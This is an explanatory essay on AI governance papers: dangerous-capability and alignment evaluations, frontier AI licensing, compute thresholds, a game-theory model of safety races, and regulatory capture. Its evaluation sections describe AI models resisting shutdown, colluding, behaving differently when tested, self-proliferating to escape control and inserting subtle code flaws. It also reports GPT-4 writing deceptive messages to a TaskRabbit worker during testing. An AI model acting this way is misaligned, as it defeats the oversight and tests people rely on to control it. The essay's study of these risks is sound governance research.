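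Other researchers have since developed the idea, partly to check that nobody has trained a model above an agreed size. This is hard to show, because an inspector who finds no sign of a forbidden training run may have looked in the wrong place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a solution called compute accounting, in which a developer shows that its declared work accounts for everything its data centres could have done, and that none of this work contributed to such a run. A hidden run would leave a gap in the total. But as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes clear, the inspector needs separate evidence of how much computing power the developer has, because a run on undeclared chips would leave no gap.

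*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges that the same tools could give governments far-reaching control over who uses AI chips and for what. One safeguard it mentions is to have developers supply the data voluntarily, without remote monitoring or control. That would suit a company that wants to prove it has kept a promise but do little about one that refuses to take part.

### What verification cannot settle

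The claims that matter most to the public are usually the hardest to check. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of safety, which is much harder to verify in general than a model's score on a particular safety test. A company could therefore prove many narrow claims without showing whether its product was safe.

Some important claims can't be verified, and a developer can tell the truth about everything it does and still have bad values. For example, it might prove that it built a surveillance system exactly as a repressive government had ordered. The authors wrote that trustworthiness also depends on a developer's values, whether it involves the people its systems affect, and what those people can do if it harms them. Avin and colleagues said that developers' motives were mostly outside the scope of their proposals.

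Somebody also has to check the claims and act on the results. Consumers who say they care about privacy often choose the more convenient product anyway, and Brundage and colleagues didn't think consumers should bear the burden of demanding evidence. Proving a claim false may not help people who lack the political power to make a company change. Brundage and colleagues concluded that regulation would be needed to make developers provide evidence for their important claims, and to limit some uses of AI.

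None of their ten recommendations is to pass such a law. One possible reason is company influence, since about a quarter of the authors worked at OpenAI or Google, which such a law would probably have covered. Another is that the authors deliberately focused on mechanisms for which the San Francisco workshop had found practical next steps, and in 2020 it would have been difficult to write a law requiring audits that nobody yet knew how to carry out.

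## The 2023 papers on dangerous-capability tests and frontier regulation

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues called for research into auditing, but they didn't say what an auditor should look for in a powerful general-purpose model, or who could make a developer submit to an audit. Two papers published six weeks apart in 2023, with seven authors in common, addressed these questions. Shevlane and colleagues described how to test whether a model could cause harm on a very large scale. Anderljung and colleagues discussed how governments could require developers to run such tests and act on the results.

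### Two questions about a model

By 2023, researchers were already testing models for bias, toxic language, false statements and copied text. Very few tests covered what Shevlane and colleagues called extreme risks, those whose harm would be very large even relative to how widely the model was used. Their examples were tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, and severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states. They also included "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse", which is much harder to measure and for which they gave no figure.

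They cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" says developers should evaluate each model in two ways. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether the model is able to cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations test whether it is inclined to. Developers need both because someone may misuse a model that follows instructions, and another model may use its abilities harmfully without anyone intending it.

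Alignment is harder to test than dangerous capabilities. Testers only need to see a model break into a computer network to know that it can, but to show that it is safe, they need confidence that it will behave well in situations they haven't tried. A model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down, for example, is poor evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent the shutdown. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" suggested using AI to write a much wider range of tests, setting traps that would tempt a badly aligned model, and examining the model's internal workings. Testers would look for models that seek power, resist shutdown, collude with other AI systems or pursue long-term goals that nobody gave them. They would also check whether malicious users can get at a model's dangerous capabilities.

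### The nine dangerous capabilities

Three of the nine capabilities on the paper's list concern influence over people. A model skilled at deception can construct believable lies, predict their effect and keep track of what it has to hide. One skilled at persuasion and manipulation can change people's beliefs or get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Political strategy means planning how to gain and use power when many people and groups are involved.

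Cyber-offence and weapons acquisition could help someone mount an attack. Cyber-offence covers finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems without being detected. Weapons acquisition covers obtaining existing weapons or helping to build new ones, including biological weapons.

Two of the capabilities, long-horizon planning and AI development, could make the others more dangerous. A model that plans well can carry out a long series of steps and adapt when something goes wrong. A model that can develop AI could build new systems with dangerous capabilities or improve existing ones.

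Situational awareness and self-proliferation would help a model escape human control. A model with situational awareness can tell whether people are testing it, so it could behave differently during tests. A self-proliferating model could break out of the system it runs on, earn money and rent computers to run other AI systems.

Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest cases to combine several dangerous capabilities. The model wouldn't need to have all of them itself, because a user might bring some of the expertise or hire people online. They therefore proposed, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Under this rule, a developer can't call a model safe just because its customers are respectable or because it has behaved well so far. The developer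 can still release a highly dangerous model, but only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine capabilities but didn't set the level at which any of them becomes dangerous. They wanted tests with a wide range of difficulty so that researchers could see a model approaching such a level. Kahn (2023), in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, judged that language models could already deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. Six weeks later, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that current models did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. Both statements could be true, since a model that can fool one person may be far from able to manipulate a government.

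Some tests already existed or were in development. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. OpenAI and its outside testers had checked whether GPT-4 could help with hacking or buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was working on a game to measure manipulation, in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

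### From test results to decisions

The developer's staff, outside researchers and independent auditors would all test each model. The staff know the model best and have the fullest access to it. Outside researchers could explore its behaviour or look for particular faults, and the auditors would help judge whether it was safe to release. The paper's lead author told Kahn that outside testing would also make companies more accountable and help to check their safety claims. The test results would inform risk assessments, which would guide decisions about training, deployment, disclosure and security.

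Before a large training run, the developer would test earlier or smaller models and try to forecast what the new one could do. It would repeat the tests at intervals during the run. If the results were worrying enough, it should delay or pause the run. It could then look for the cause, change the data or training methods, or train a smaller model. The authors warned against changes that only improve the test score. They also advised developers to have other work ready for idle chips and to avoid promising customers or investors a firm release date for a particular model.

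Pausing a training run is expensive, so this advice was more demanding than the recommendations of the 2018 and 2020 reports. But Shevlane and colleagues didn't say which results would justify a pause, and at first the developer would decide for itself. They thought an auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky run "in mature governance regimes".

The deployment assessment would cover whether to release the model and under what restrictions. The developer could limit the number of users, the tools the model can operate or how long it can act without supervision. The developer would release the model gradually as evidence of safety accumulated, keep testing it afterwards and withdraw it if necessary. The paper applied some of these measures to use inside the company. A model that helps engineers write code could insert subtle flaws, so the model might need testing before staff use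 it.

Developers would also report worrying results to regulators, researchers and each other, and share their risk assessments before release. Competitors could find this hard to accept. Kahn noted that OpenAI had refused to publish even basic information about GPT-4, largely for competitive reasons. Developers would also have to guard against thieves, their own staff and the model itself. They might isolate the model from other computers, require two people to authorise any change to the systems it runs on, and prepare to shut it down quickly.

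Most of the workflow is for companies, but the paper ends with advice to governments. They could require external audits of highly capable general-purpose models and of developers' risk assessments, and make clear in regulation that nobody should deploy a model that poses extreme risks.

### What the tests could miss

Shevlane and colleagues called model evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and listed several reasons why a dangerous model might pass:

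- The danger may depend on something outside the model, such as a tool that somebody invents later.
- Testers may not think of every way in which a model could cause extreme harm.
- A model may have abilities that nobody has discovered, or may behave well because it can tell that it is being tested.
- Some abilities appear only in larger models, so tests on smaller ones won't predict them.
- There were too few outside organisations able to carry out tests and audits.
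- People may trust the results too much and release a risky model because it passed.

Researchers could make progress on some of these. Google DeepMind (2024) described methods for estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, which might give some warning of a new ability. But better measurements won't help much with a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

The tests could also cause harm. Criminals or governments might learn from a published result that an attack is possible, and someone could use the test questions to train a dangerous model. Developers might cut corners on safety if a competitor's results showed that they were falling behind. During the tests on GPT-4, ARC Evals used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. In the extreme case, a badly run test for self-proliferation could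 let the model proliferate.

A developer might also train its model to pass the tests. The authors compared this to Volkswagen designing cars to cheat in emissions tests, and suggested that auditors keep some tests secret. More subtly, if developers repeatedly abandon models that fail and keep those that pass, they may gradually select for training methods that produce models which hide their faults.

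The paper excluded structural risk, which depends heavily on how AI interacts with society, politics and the economy. Like the 2018 report, it therefore didn't deal with the concentration of power in AI companies. It also excluded the risk that a model does an important job badly, which the authors thought existing tests could handle better.

### Why ordinary rules might not be enough

Anderljung and colleagues started from the same concern but wrote mainly for governments. They defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. They wrote "could" because they wanted some rules to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They excluded narrow systems, such as a program that only designs toxic molecules,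 because the developers would know what these systems were for and more specific laws could cover them.

Many existing proposals regulated AI according to its use, with stricter rules for hospitals or the police, for example. "Frontier AI Regulation" identified three problems that such rules would leave unsolved.

The unexpected capabilities problem is that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as certain kinds of arithmetic, can improve suddenly. Users also discover abilities after release. Long after GPT-3 came out, people found that it solved problems better if they asked it to reason step by step. Some researchers argue that the sudden jumps are an illusion caused by scoring answers as right or wrong, and that a finer measure would show steady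 progress. "Frontier AI Regulation" replies that success or failure is often what matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that researchers may not know in advance which finer measure would predict it.

The deployment safety problem is that developers can't reliably stop a released model from causing harm. Users find ways around safeguards, and because AI is dual-use, a developer can't always tell a harmful request from a legitimate one.

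The proliferation problem is that a model can spread quickly once it exists. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to make, but far less to use. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, people posted it on several websites within a week. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting it to imitate ChatGPT, though later work suggested that models adapted this way didn't match ChatGPT's abilities. Other models spread more slowly. Outsiders took about two years to reproduce DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

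These examples support the claim that AI capabilities spread, but none involved a capability that met the authors' standard of severe danger. They also acknowledged that their examples weren't necessarily typical and that some were beneficial.

### From voluntary standards to licences

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation. The first was a process for setting safety standards, involving at least AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. The second was a way for regulators to see what developers were building. Companies might have to report on their models and submit to audits, and the law could protect employees who revealed safety problems. The third was a way to make developers comply, for which they described several options.

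Under voluntary certification, an outside body would check whether a company met the standards. Governments could start this quickly, and it would build expertise for later rules, but a company could decline to take part.

A supervisory authority could make the standards compulsory. It could publicly name companies that broke the standards, fine them or, in serious cases, bar them from the market. However, it would mostly act after companies had broken the rules.

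A deployment licence would require a developer to show that a model met the safety standards before releasing it widely, much as drug companies must test a medicine before selling it. But someone could steal a model before its release, and a company could use a powerful model internally without releasing it. The paper therefore also considered development licences, which might require a developer to protect its models from theft and assess the risks before starting a new training run. It compared these with American rules that require special certificates for experimental aircraft, and registration for most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens.

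To keep licences from shutting out smaller organisations, the authors suggested subsidies to help them comply.

### The proposed safety standards

The paper also proposed an initial set of standards. Developers would assess each model's dangerous capabilities and how controllable it was, roughly Shevlane and colleagues' two questions. They would bring in outside experts with enough time, money and access to test the model properly. They would follow agreed rules for how a model could be released given its results, and repeat the assessment when they learned something new.

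Anderljung and colleagues illustrated the release rules with examples from biology.

| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer simple school biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions under frontier AI rules |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and summarises scientific literature as well as a person, but has no new insights | Keep the model away from high-risk parties and monitor it closely, perhaps for 12 months |
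| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape them | Use strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users, limits on modifying the model or release for beneficial uses only |
| Severe risks that the developer can't confidently reduce | An assistant that can design a pathogen able to cause a pandemic like COVID-19 and order its manufacture | Don't release it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

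A capability would count as dangerous only if it significantly increased the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model. If instructions for making a weapon were already easy to find, a model that repeated them would add little risk. Developers would run a shorter assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. They would also need to be able to withdraw a model at short notice. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so the authors advised against open release until it appeared safe enough.

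### How firmly the authors committed themselves

Anderljung and colleagues argued firmly that governments would have to intervene, because self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public sufficiently, but they were much more cautious about how. They presented licensing as one option and thought it justified only for the riskiest AI activities, when there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches appeared inadequate. They wrote that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could create excessive burdens.

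Anderljung and two co-authors were similarly tentative in a summary of the paper. They wrote that the right regime "may even include licensing requirements", but listed as an open question whether licensing would be "both warranted and feasible right now". Citing the paper as a demand for immediate licensing therefore overstates its position.

"Frontier AI Regulation" also acknowledges that its definition of frontier AI is too imprecise for a law. The definition covers models that could be dangerous, so somebody has to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Appendix A considers simpler tests, such as covering any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, for example 10^26 FLOP. A developer can work out before training begins whether a model will exceed that threshold. The computing power alone would have cost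 roughly $100 million or more at 2023 prices, so any company training such a model could probably afford to comply.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as methods improve, because developers can get the same abilities from less computation. Someone could also take a freely available model from just below the threshold and train it further. The paper suggested lowering the threshold over time and placing some minimal conditions on the open release of models somewhat below it. It also considered covering only models more capable than any that testers had already found safe, but it is hard to know in advance which models those will be. It concluded that none of the approaches was fully satisfying.

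"Frontier AI Regulation" estimated that its example threshold of 10^26 FLOP was perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train a model. The threshold would therefore have put little or no immediate burden on the companies whose staff helped write the paper, although those companies were among the most likely to cross it next.

Several of the paper's warnings are about too much regulation. Badly designed rules could slow useful innovation, including safety research, or become fixed before anyone understood the technology. Regulators might keep adding to the list of dangerous capabilities until it covered harmless models. Companies might move to countries with looser rules, although they would have less reason to leave if a country's law applied to any model offered to its residents. Licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and governments could abuse their control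 over who develops AI.

The authors were also unsure how soon dangerous capabilities would arrive and whether advanced models would remain expensive to train. If millions of people could afford to train one, governments might have to focus on preventing harmful uses and defending against them.

Some of the same researchers were more specific in January 2024, when Anderljung and colleagues called for government oversight, probably led by a new federal body. For the riskiest systems, they thought a company might have to make a "safety case", persuading the regulator that its model didn't pose unacceptable risks. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has more technical expertise than the regulator. They still wrote that intervention "may involve" licensing.

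In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended regulating frontier AI mostly through broad principles at first, such as a duty to make it safe and secure, and adding more specific rules as regulators gained experience. They assumed that developers were best placed to invent new safety practices but had incentives that didn't match the public interest. Regulators would therefore have to watch closely how companies interpreted the principles, and Schuett and colleagues urged governments to build the necessary expertise quickly.

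### One model under both papers

The evaluation paper describes the tests, and the regulation paper describes how the law could require companies to run them. A company can skip the tests or ignore the results unless it has a legal duty to act on them. A regulator also needs good tests to have a sound basis for granting or refusing a licence, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that a robust and comprehensive set of tests did not yet exist.

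Suppose a company plans a general-purpose assistant with one trillion parameters and 35 trillion tokens of training data. Using the same formula as before, training will take about:

6 × 1 trillion × 35 trillion = 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This is above the 10^26 threshold, so if the law used that figure, the company would know in advance that it was covered. If it needed a development licence, it might have to show that it could protect the model from theft and had assessed the risks. The company tests some smaller versions of the model, which know little about viruses, and forecasts that the full model won't be dangerous.

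Halfway through training, the company tests a saved copy and finds it can predict which variants of a virus would escape existing vaccines. This is an example of the unexpected capabilities problem. The company pauses the run, as Shevlane and colleagues advised, and discovers that the model learned this from the same data that makes it good at designing vaccines. It could remove the data or train a smaller model, but it decides the medical benefits are worth keeping and finishes the run under tighter security.

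The finished model can't make a virus itself, but a user with a laboratory might be able to make one with its help. Under the rule of thumb, the company has to assume that someone will misuse the model, so it treats the model as highly dangerous. In the regulation paper's table, the model belongs in the third row, for models with some severe risks but some safe uses.

The company then tests whether the model resists malicious users. If it refuses 999 out of every 1,000 disguised requests for dangerous help, and each request has the same chance of success, someone who sends 10,000 can expect about ten to work. The auditors conclude that refusals alone aren't enough, and recommend giving access only to vetted researchers, without letting them modify the model.

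The company's managers would rather sell the model to everyone. If no law applies, they can overrule the auditors, and the public may never hear about the test results. Under voluntary certification, the company might lose its certificate. A supervisory authority could fine the company or order it to withdraw the model, but by then some users might already have obtained dangerous help. If the company needs a deployment licence, it can't legally release the model widely until the regulator agrees. The regulator has to decide whether the auditors' evidence is good enough, which requires expertise it may not have.

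Suppose the company accepts the restrictions. A year later, one of its regular assessments shows that the model can use new laboratory software to order the manufacture of a dangerous virus. If the company can't confidently prevent this, the model moves to the fourth row and the company withdraws it. The company can do so because the model runs only on its own computers.

Meanwhile a competitor has found a more efficient training method and built an equally capable model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is below the threshold of 10^26, so these rules don't require the competitor to look for the same ability. If the regulator had already lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25, the rules would have applied.

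## The case that joint papers serve the public

In that example, a company withdraws a dangerous model while its competitor has no duty to test an equally capable one. People who think joint papers serve the public believe company staff can help solve this problem. Staff know things that outsiders need to write workable rules, and when staff propose rules in public, outsiders can hold the company to them. If developers can also check on each other, each can be careful without falling behind.

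### What company staff know

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a regulator who can't tell how risky an AI system is may be too strict or too lenient. They thought customers were in a similar position, since few people can judge a complex model any better than they can judge the software in an aeroplane. Even the developer may be overconfident about its own system. All three authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so this is a company paper, but they also co-wrote the 2020 joint report.

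*Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the paper, describes a hypothetical company that sells software for drones. The software fails rarely enough to satisfy the regulator, but the company knows that a popular feature, which explains the software's decisions, gives misleading explanations meant to reassure people. The regulator lacks the expertise to notice, and other companies do the same until there is a catastrophe. An engineer at any of these companies could probably have told the regulator what to test.

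Some of this knowledge is practical. Shevlane and colleagues thought of keeping other work ready for chips that a pause leaves idle, which might not occur to someone who had never managed a large training run.

The people who write joint papers describe their aims in similar terms. Brundage and colleagues wrote that collaboration between sectors would be critical, partly because some of their mechanisms work only when one organisation's actions let others scrutinise its competitors. GovAI says its purpose is to help governments, technology companies and other institutions make better decisions about AI, through research and guidance. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it says it wants to find more ways to be useful to decision-makers. Because GovAI advises both governments and companies, it has an obvious reason to write with company staff.

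But governments can get information from companies without co-writing papers with them. Legislators can ask executives to testify, and a law can require developers to report what they are building and punish them for lying. A co-author from a company can leave out whatever the company wants to keep secret.

Company staff also can't publish everything they would like to. Brundage gave this as one reason for leaving in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024). He thought it reasonable for companies to limit publishing somewhat, and had helped write OpenAI's limits, but for him they had "become too much". He expected to lose access to some information by leaving, but he thought enough was already public to show that governments should act urgently, and he saw no large gap between what the labs' models could do and what the public could use. If he was right, outsiders in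 2024 needed less help from company staff to understand what models could do than the argument suggests.

Defenders can reply that legislators need to know what to ask. For example, if a law had required developers to report their computing power in 2020, the figures would have been hard to compare, and company staff could have explained this before the law was drafted. Joint papers can also propose legal duties, such as the reports and audits that Anderljung and colleagues discussed. The reply is good where regulators need practical knowledge of how developers work, but weaker where they need facts about a particular model, especially unflattering ones, which a company is unlikely to volunteer.

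### A standard to hold companies to

According to Brundage and colleagues, corporate codes of ethics are far from sufficient, but they can help by "establishing criteria that a developer concedes are appropriate for evaluating its behavior". Defenders can make a similar argument for joint papers. If an OpenAI employee recommends that developers share more about their AI incidents, a journalist can ask whether OpenAI does so, and the company would find it hard to dismiss the idea as coming from people who don't understand the industry.

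Outsiders already judge companies against published documents. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* describes a rubric its researchers designed to assess developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. But a company issues its own safety framework and has to answer for it, whereas it can say that a joint paper represents only the views of the employees who wrote it. The authors' notes on the 2020 and 2023 papers make this easy to say.

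Employees may also hesitate to propose anything that embarrasses their employer. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had berated Helen Toner, then a member of its board, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner, who was also an author of the 2020 report, had more protection than an ordinary employee would have had, because the board could dismiss Altman and briefly did.

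If a company reviews its employees' papers before publication, outsiders can at least infer that it was willing to allow the proposals that were published. They can't see which proposals it blocked or which ones employees never put forward, and those might have been the most demanding.

Brundage and colleagues discussed stronger commitments, such as the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. They suggested making such promises legally binding. A joint paper does not bind a company, so its defenders can claim only that it makes the company's inaction easier to notice and harder to excuse. That claim is stronger when the company publicly endorses the proposals, as OpenAI partly did when it said it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms proposed in 2020.

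### Why a careful developer might fall behind

The third argument starts from what developers give up to be careful. Askell and colleagues defined responsible development as keeping the risk of harm acceptably low, which includes testing systems, studying their likely effects on society and being willing to delay or abandon them. This takes time and money. A developer may also have to accept worse performance, for example by limiting the speed of a self-driving car, or give up a profitable product, such as a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties.

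In most industries, companies recover some of what they spend on safety because customers prefer safe products, courts award damages and regulators punish negligence. Askell and colleagues thought these incentives were weaker in AI. Customers often can't tell which system is safer, and the harm may fall on someone else. If a court buys a biased program for assessing defendants, for example, the defendants suffer more than the court does. In 2019 there were also few laws or standards specifically for AI.

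Competition can make this worse. Suppose several companies are developing similar systems and the first to finish will earn the most. If one spends less on safety to work faster, its competitors become less likely to finish first, so they have a reason to cut their own safety spending too. They may all end up with about the same chances as before, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues called this a "race to the bottom".

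A small game with invented payoffs illustrates the problem. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or hasty. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being hasty and 3 by being careful. If B is hasty, A gets 1 by being hasty and nothing by being careful. A therefore does better by being hasty whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both are hasty and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

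Trust alone doesn't solve this. Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability t. A can expect 3t from being careful and 4t + (1 − t) = 3t + 1 from being hasty. Haste is always worth 1 more, even if A is certain that B will be careful.

Askell and colleagues identified five things that make cooperation more attractive:

- more confidence that the other company will cooperate;
- a larger reward when both cooperate;
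- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates when the other doesn't;
- a smaller gain for a company that takes advantage of the other's cooperation;
- a worse result when neither cooperates.

They used "cooperation" to mean taking proper precautions, so the companies would still compete on everything else. A penalty for haste works through the last two items on the list.

### What verification would have to do

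Now suppose that an inspector detects haste with probability p, and that a developer caught being hasty loses L. Haste then costs p × L on average. Against a careful rival, a hasty developer can expect 4 − p × L, compared with 3 for being careful. Against a hasty rival, it can expect 1 − p × L, compared with 0. Being careful is therefore better in both cases when:

p × L > 1

Catching hasty developers changes nothing without a penalty, even if the inspector catches every one. If the inspector catches half of them, the penalty has to be more than 2. If the inspector catches one in ten, the penalty has to be more than 10, which is two and a half times the most a developer can earn in this game.

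The inspector may also accuse careful developers by mistake. If this happens with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f) × L > 1. With detection at 50% and false accusations at 10%, the penalty has to be more than 2.5.

An inspector therefore has to be able to tell careful developers from hasty ones, which is hard. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that companies can be more or less careful, that some may fall short without meaning to, and that an agreement may not make clear what counts as breaking it. The inspector also needs evidence of how careful the developer was, which a measurement of its computing power does not provide.

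If an inspector discovers the problem only after the hasty developer has taken most of the market, a penalty that would have worked earlier may be too small. Checks also have to continue because, as Brundage noted, developers may worry that a careful competitor will later change its mind.

### Who imposes the penalty

The mechanisms in the 2020 report could raise p, the chance of detecting haste, but none of its recommendations would create the penalty L. The fines and licences in the 2023 regulation paper could create that penalty.

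Other industries have tried to regulate themselves. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares the results within the industry. The American chemical industry had a similar programme, Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues noted that experts generally consider the nuclear institute more successful, and suggested this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions.

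Private companies could also impose some costs. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage announced a non-profit he had co-founded to promote independent audits of AI developers. He suggested that insurers could consider audits when setting prices, and that large customers could consider them when choosing what to buy. He linked this work to the 2020 report and to the idea that competitors need to trust each other to follow common standards, so that "no one can get ahead by cutting corners".

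Penalties have limits even when the law provides for them. A company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of being sued may do little to deter it from risking a catastrophe. Governments competing to attract AI companies may also hesitate to impose penalties.

### How defenders can answer

One reply is that competitors who meet repeatedly can punish each other. Suppose developer A is hasty once and B responds by being hasty from then on. Over two rounds, A gets 4 and then 1, for a total of 5, while two careful developers would have got 6 each. But this deters A only if B can notice the haste and there is a second round that matters. Askell and colleagues warned that if AI progress is very rapid, the competition may be more like a single round.

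Another reply is that the payoffs may be wrong. Suppose a hasty developer gets only 2 against a careful one, perhaps because its staff and customers dislike its haste. Each developer would then do better by being careful if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to be careful. Verification could work without any penalty, by giving each developer good reason to believe that the other is being careful.

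Askell and colleagues believed that many AI companies would prefer to be more careful than competition allowed. They usually assumed that companies cared only about profit, but described this as a worst case and warned that treating companies as if it were true could make it true. They also acknowledged that there may be less of a race to prevent if being first isn't much of an advantage, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

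The game also leaves out the public. Two shops in a price war face a similar problem, because each would earn more if both kept prices high, but their customers benefit from the competition. Helping companies cooperate serves the public only if their haste would harm people outside the companies and the precautions they agree on reduce that harm.

Still, the game shows why company staff might sincerely propose rules that constrain their own employer. A developer that expects a payoff of 1 from a race can get 3 if an effective penalty makes both developers careful. OpenAI has similarly argued that airlines benefit commercially when governments take safety seriously.

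### What this view predicts

If the papers mainly serve the public, one would expect companies to adopt recommendations that go against their commercial interests, such as giving auditors access to confidential material or delaying a profitable release after a worrying test, and to do so more often when competitors face the same checks and penalties. One would also expect governments to turn some of the proposals into laws that the companies would not have chosen, with penalties that apply to the largest developers. Promises that are easy to keep and laws that the companies asked for would be much weaker evidence, because a company acting only in its own interest might accept those too.

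## The case that joint papers serve the largest developers

A company can gain from a law that costs it money if the law costs its competitors more. People who think joint papers serve the largest developers start from this possibility. They needn't think any author was dishonest, since company staff may sincerely want safer AI and still tend to propose rules their employer can afford.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) traces the classic account of regulatory capture to the economist George Stigler, who in 1971 described established companies supporting strict rules, such as licensing, to keep newcomers out of a market. The legal paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

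### How a costly rule can pay

Suppose a law requires every developer of advanced models to spend $10 million a year on tests, audits and legal advice (the figures in this example are invented). A company with yearly revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on complying, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 20%.

A licence also takes time to get. If the regulator needs six months to decide, an established developer can keep selling its previous model, but a newcomer with nothing to sell still has to pay for staff and chips. If those cost $20 million a month, the wait would cost the newcomer $120 million, or 12 times the yearly cost of complying.

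Suppose the law keeps out the newcomer, which would have reduced the established company's yearly profit by $50 million. The established company has paid $10 million to avoid losing $50 million, so it is $40 million better off. If the newcomer enters the market despite the law, the established company is $10 million worse off and has a reason to oppose the law.

A compute threshold weakens this argument. The company with $50 million in revenue could hardly have afforded to train a model at the regulation paper's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, with or without a licence. An economist at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs costing billions of dollars. But a threshold doesn't protect a challenger about to cross it, and established developers have the most to fear from such challengers.

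Anderljung and colleagues recognised that regulation can make established companies more powerful, and wrote that the people designing it should actively combat this. They wanted governments to keep the burden as small as possible, especially for developers with fewer resources. People trying to keep competitors out would be unlikely to give this advice, but a warning against overregulation also suits a company that wants few rules for itself.

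A rule can also help large companies and still be justified. Drug companies have to test medicines before selling them, which is easier for a large company than a small one, but few people would abolish the tests for that reason. Wei and colleagues count an outcome as capture only if industry influence produced it and it harms the public interest. Critics therefore have to show that a licence would add little safety for its cost, or that a rule less favourable to large companies would work as well.

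### Future models and academic names

The regulation paper's focus on future models may also have helped the companies, because developers could have kept selling their existing products without a licence. However, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems, and that many of their proposed standards, including outside scrutiny, would suit current models.

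Academic co-authors can make a company's proposals more credible. If OpenAI alone had proposed licences for its own industry, many readers would have treated it as lobbying. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes a similar complaint about the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded. Some people from its non-profit members concluded that they had no power in it and that their membership mostly served "a legitimating function". The human rights organisation Access Now left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes.

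Co-authors have more control than members of such a partnership, because they can rewrite the text or take their names off it. They may also gain credibility from the companies, whose engineers can make a proposal look practical.

### Howard's reply to the regulation paper

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai and wrote its 2019 post about GPT-2, published a long reply within days of the regulation paper. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that licensing could put the most powerful technology in history in the hands of a few companies.

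His essay began as a review of the paper. Anderljung and Leung gave him drafts to criticise before publication, and their co-author Shavit helped him strengthen his objections. The authors thank him in the paper for his feedback and evidently didn't avoid criticism on this point, but the published version still includes the licences he objected to.

Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it to cause harm. He argued that a developer can prevent misuse only by withholding the model itself and offering a restricted service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in ChatGPT. He concluded that a law requiring safe models would leave very few people with access to a complete model.

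People inside the companies could still use the model without restrictions, study its internal workings, adapt it to new tasks and use it to build a better one, so their lead over everyone else would grow. Outsiders would have a strong reason to train their own model, steal one or find a job that let them use one. A board that decided who could build the best models might become the most powerful group in the world, and companies would have a strong incentive to try to capture it.

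He argued that if AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten society, licences would be unnecessary and might protect a few companies from competition, which he thought society could live with. But if AI becomes more powerful than any earlier technology, he argued, licences would concentrate that power. His objection is therefore strongest in the situation that licences are meant for.

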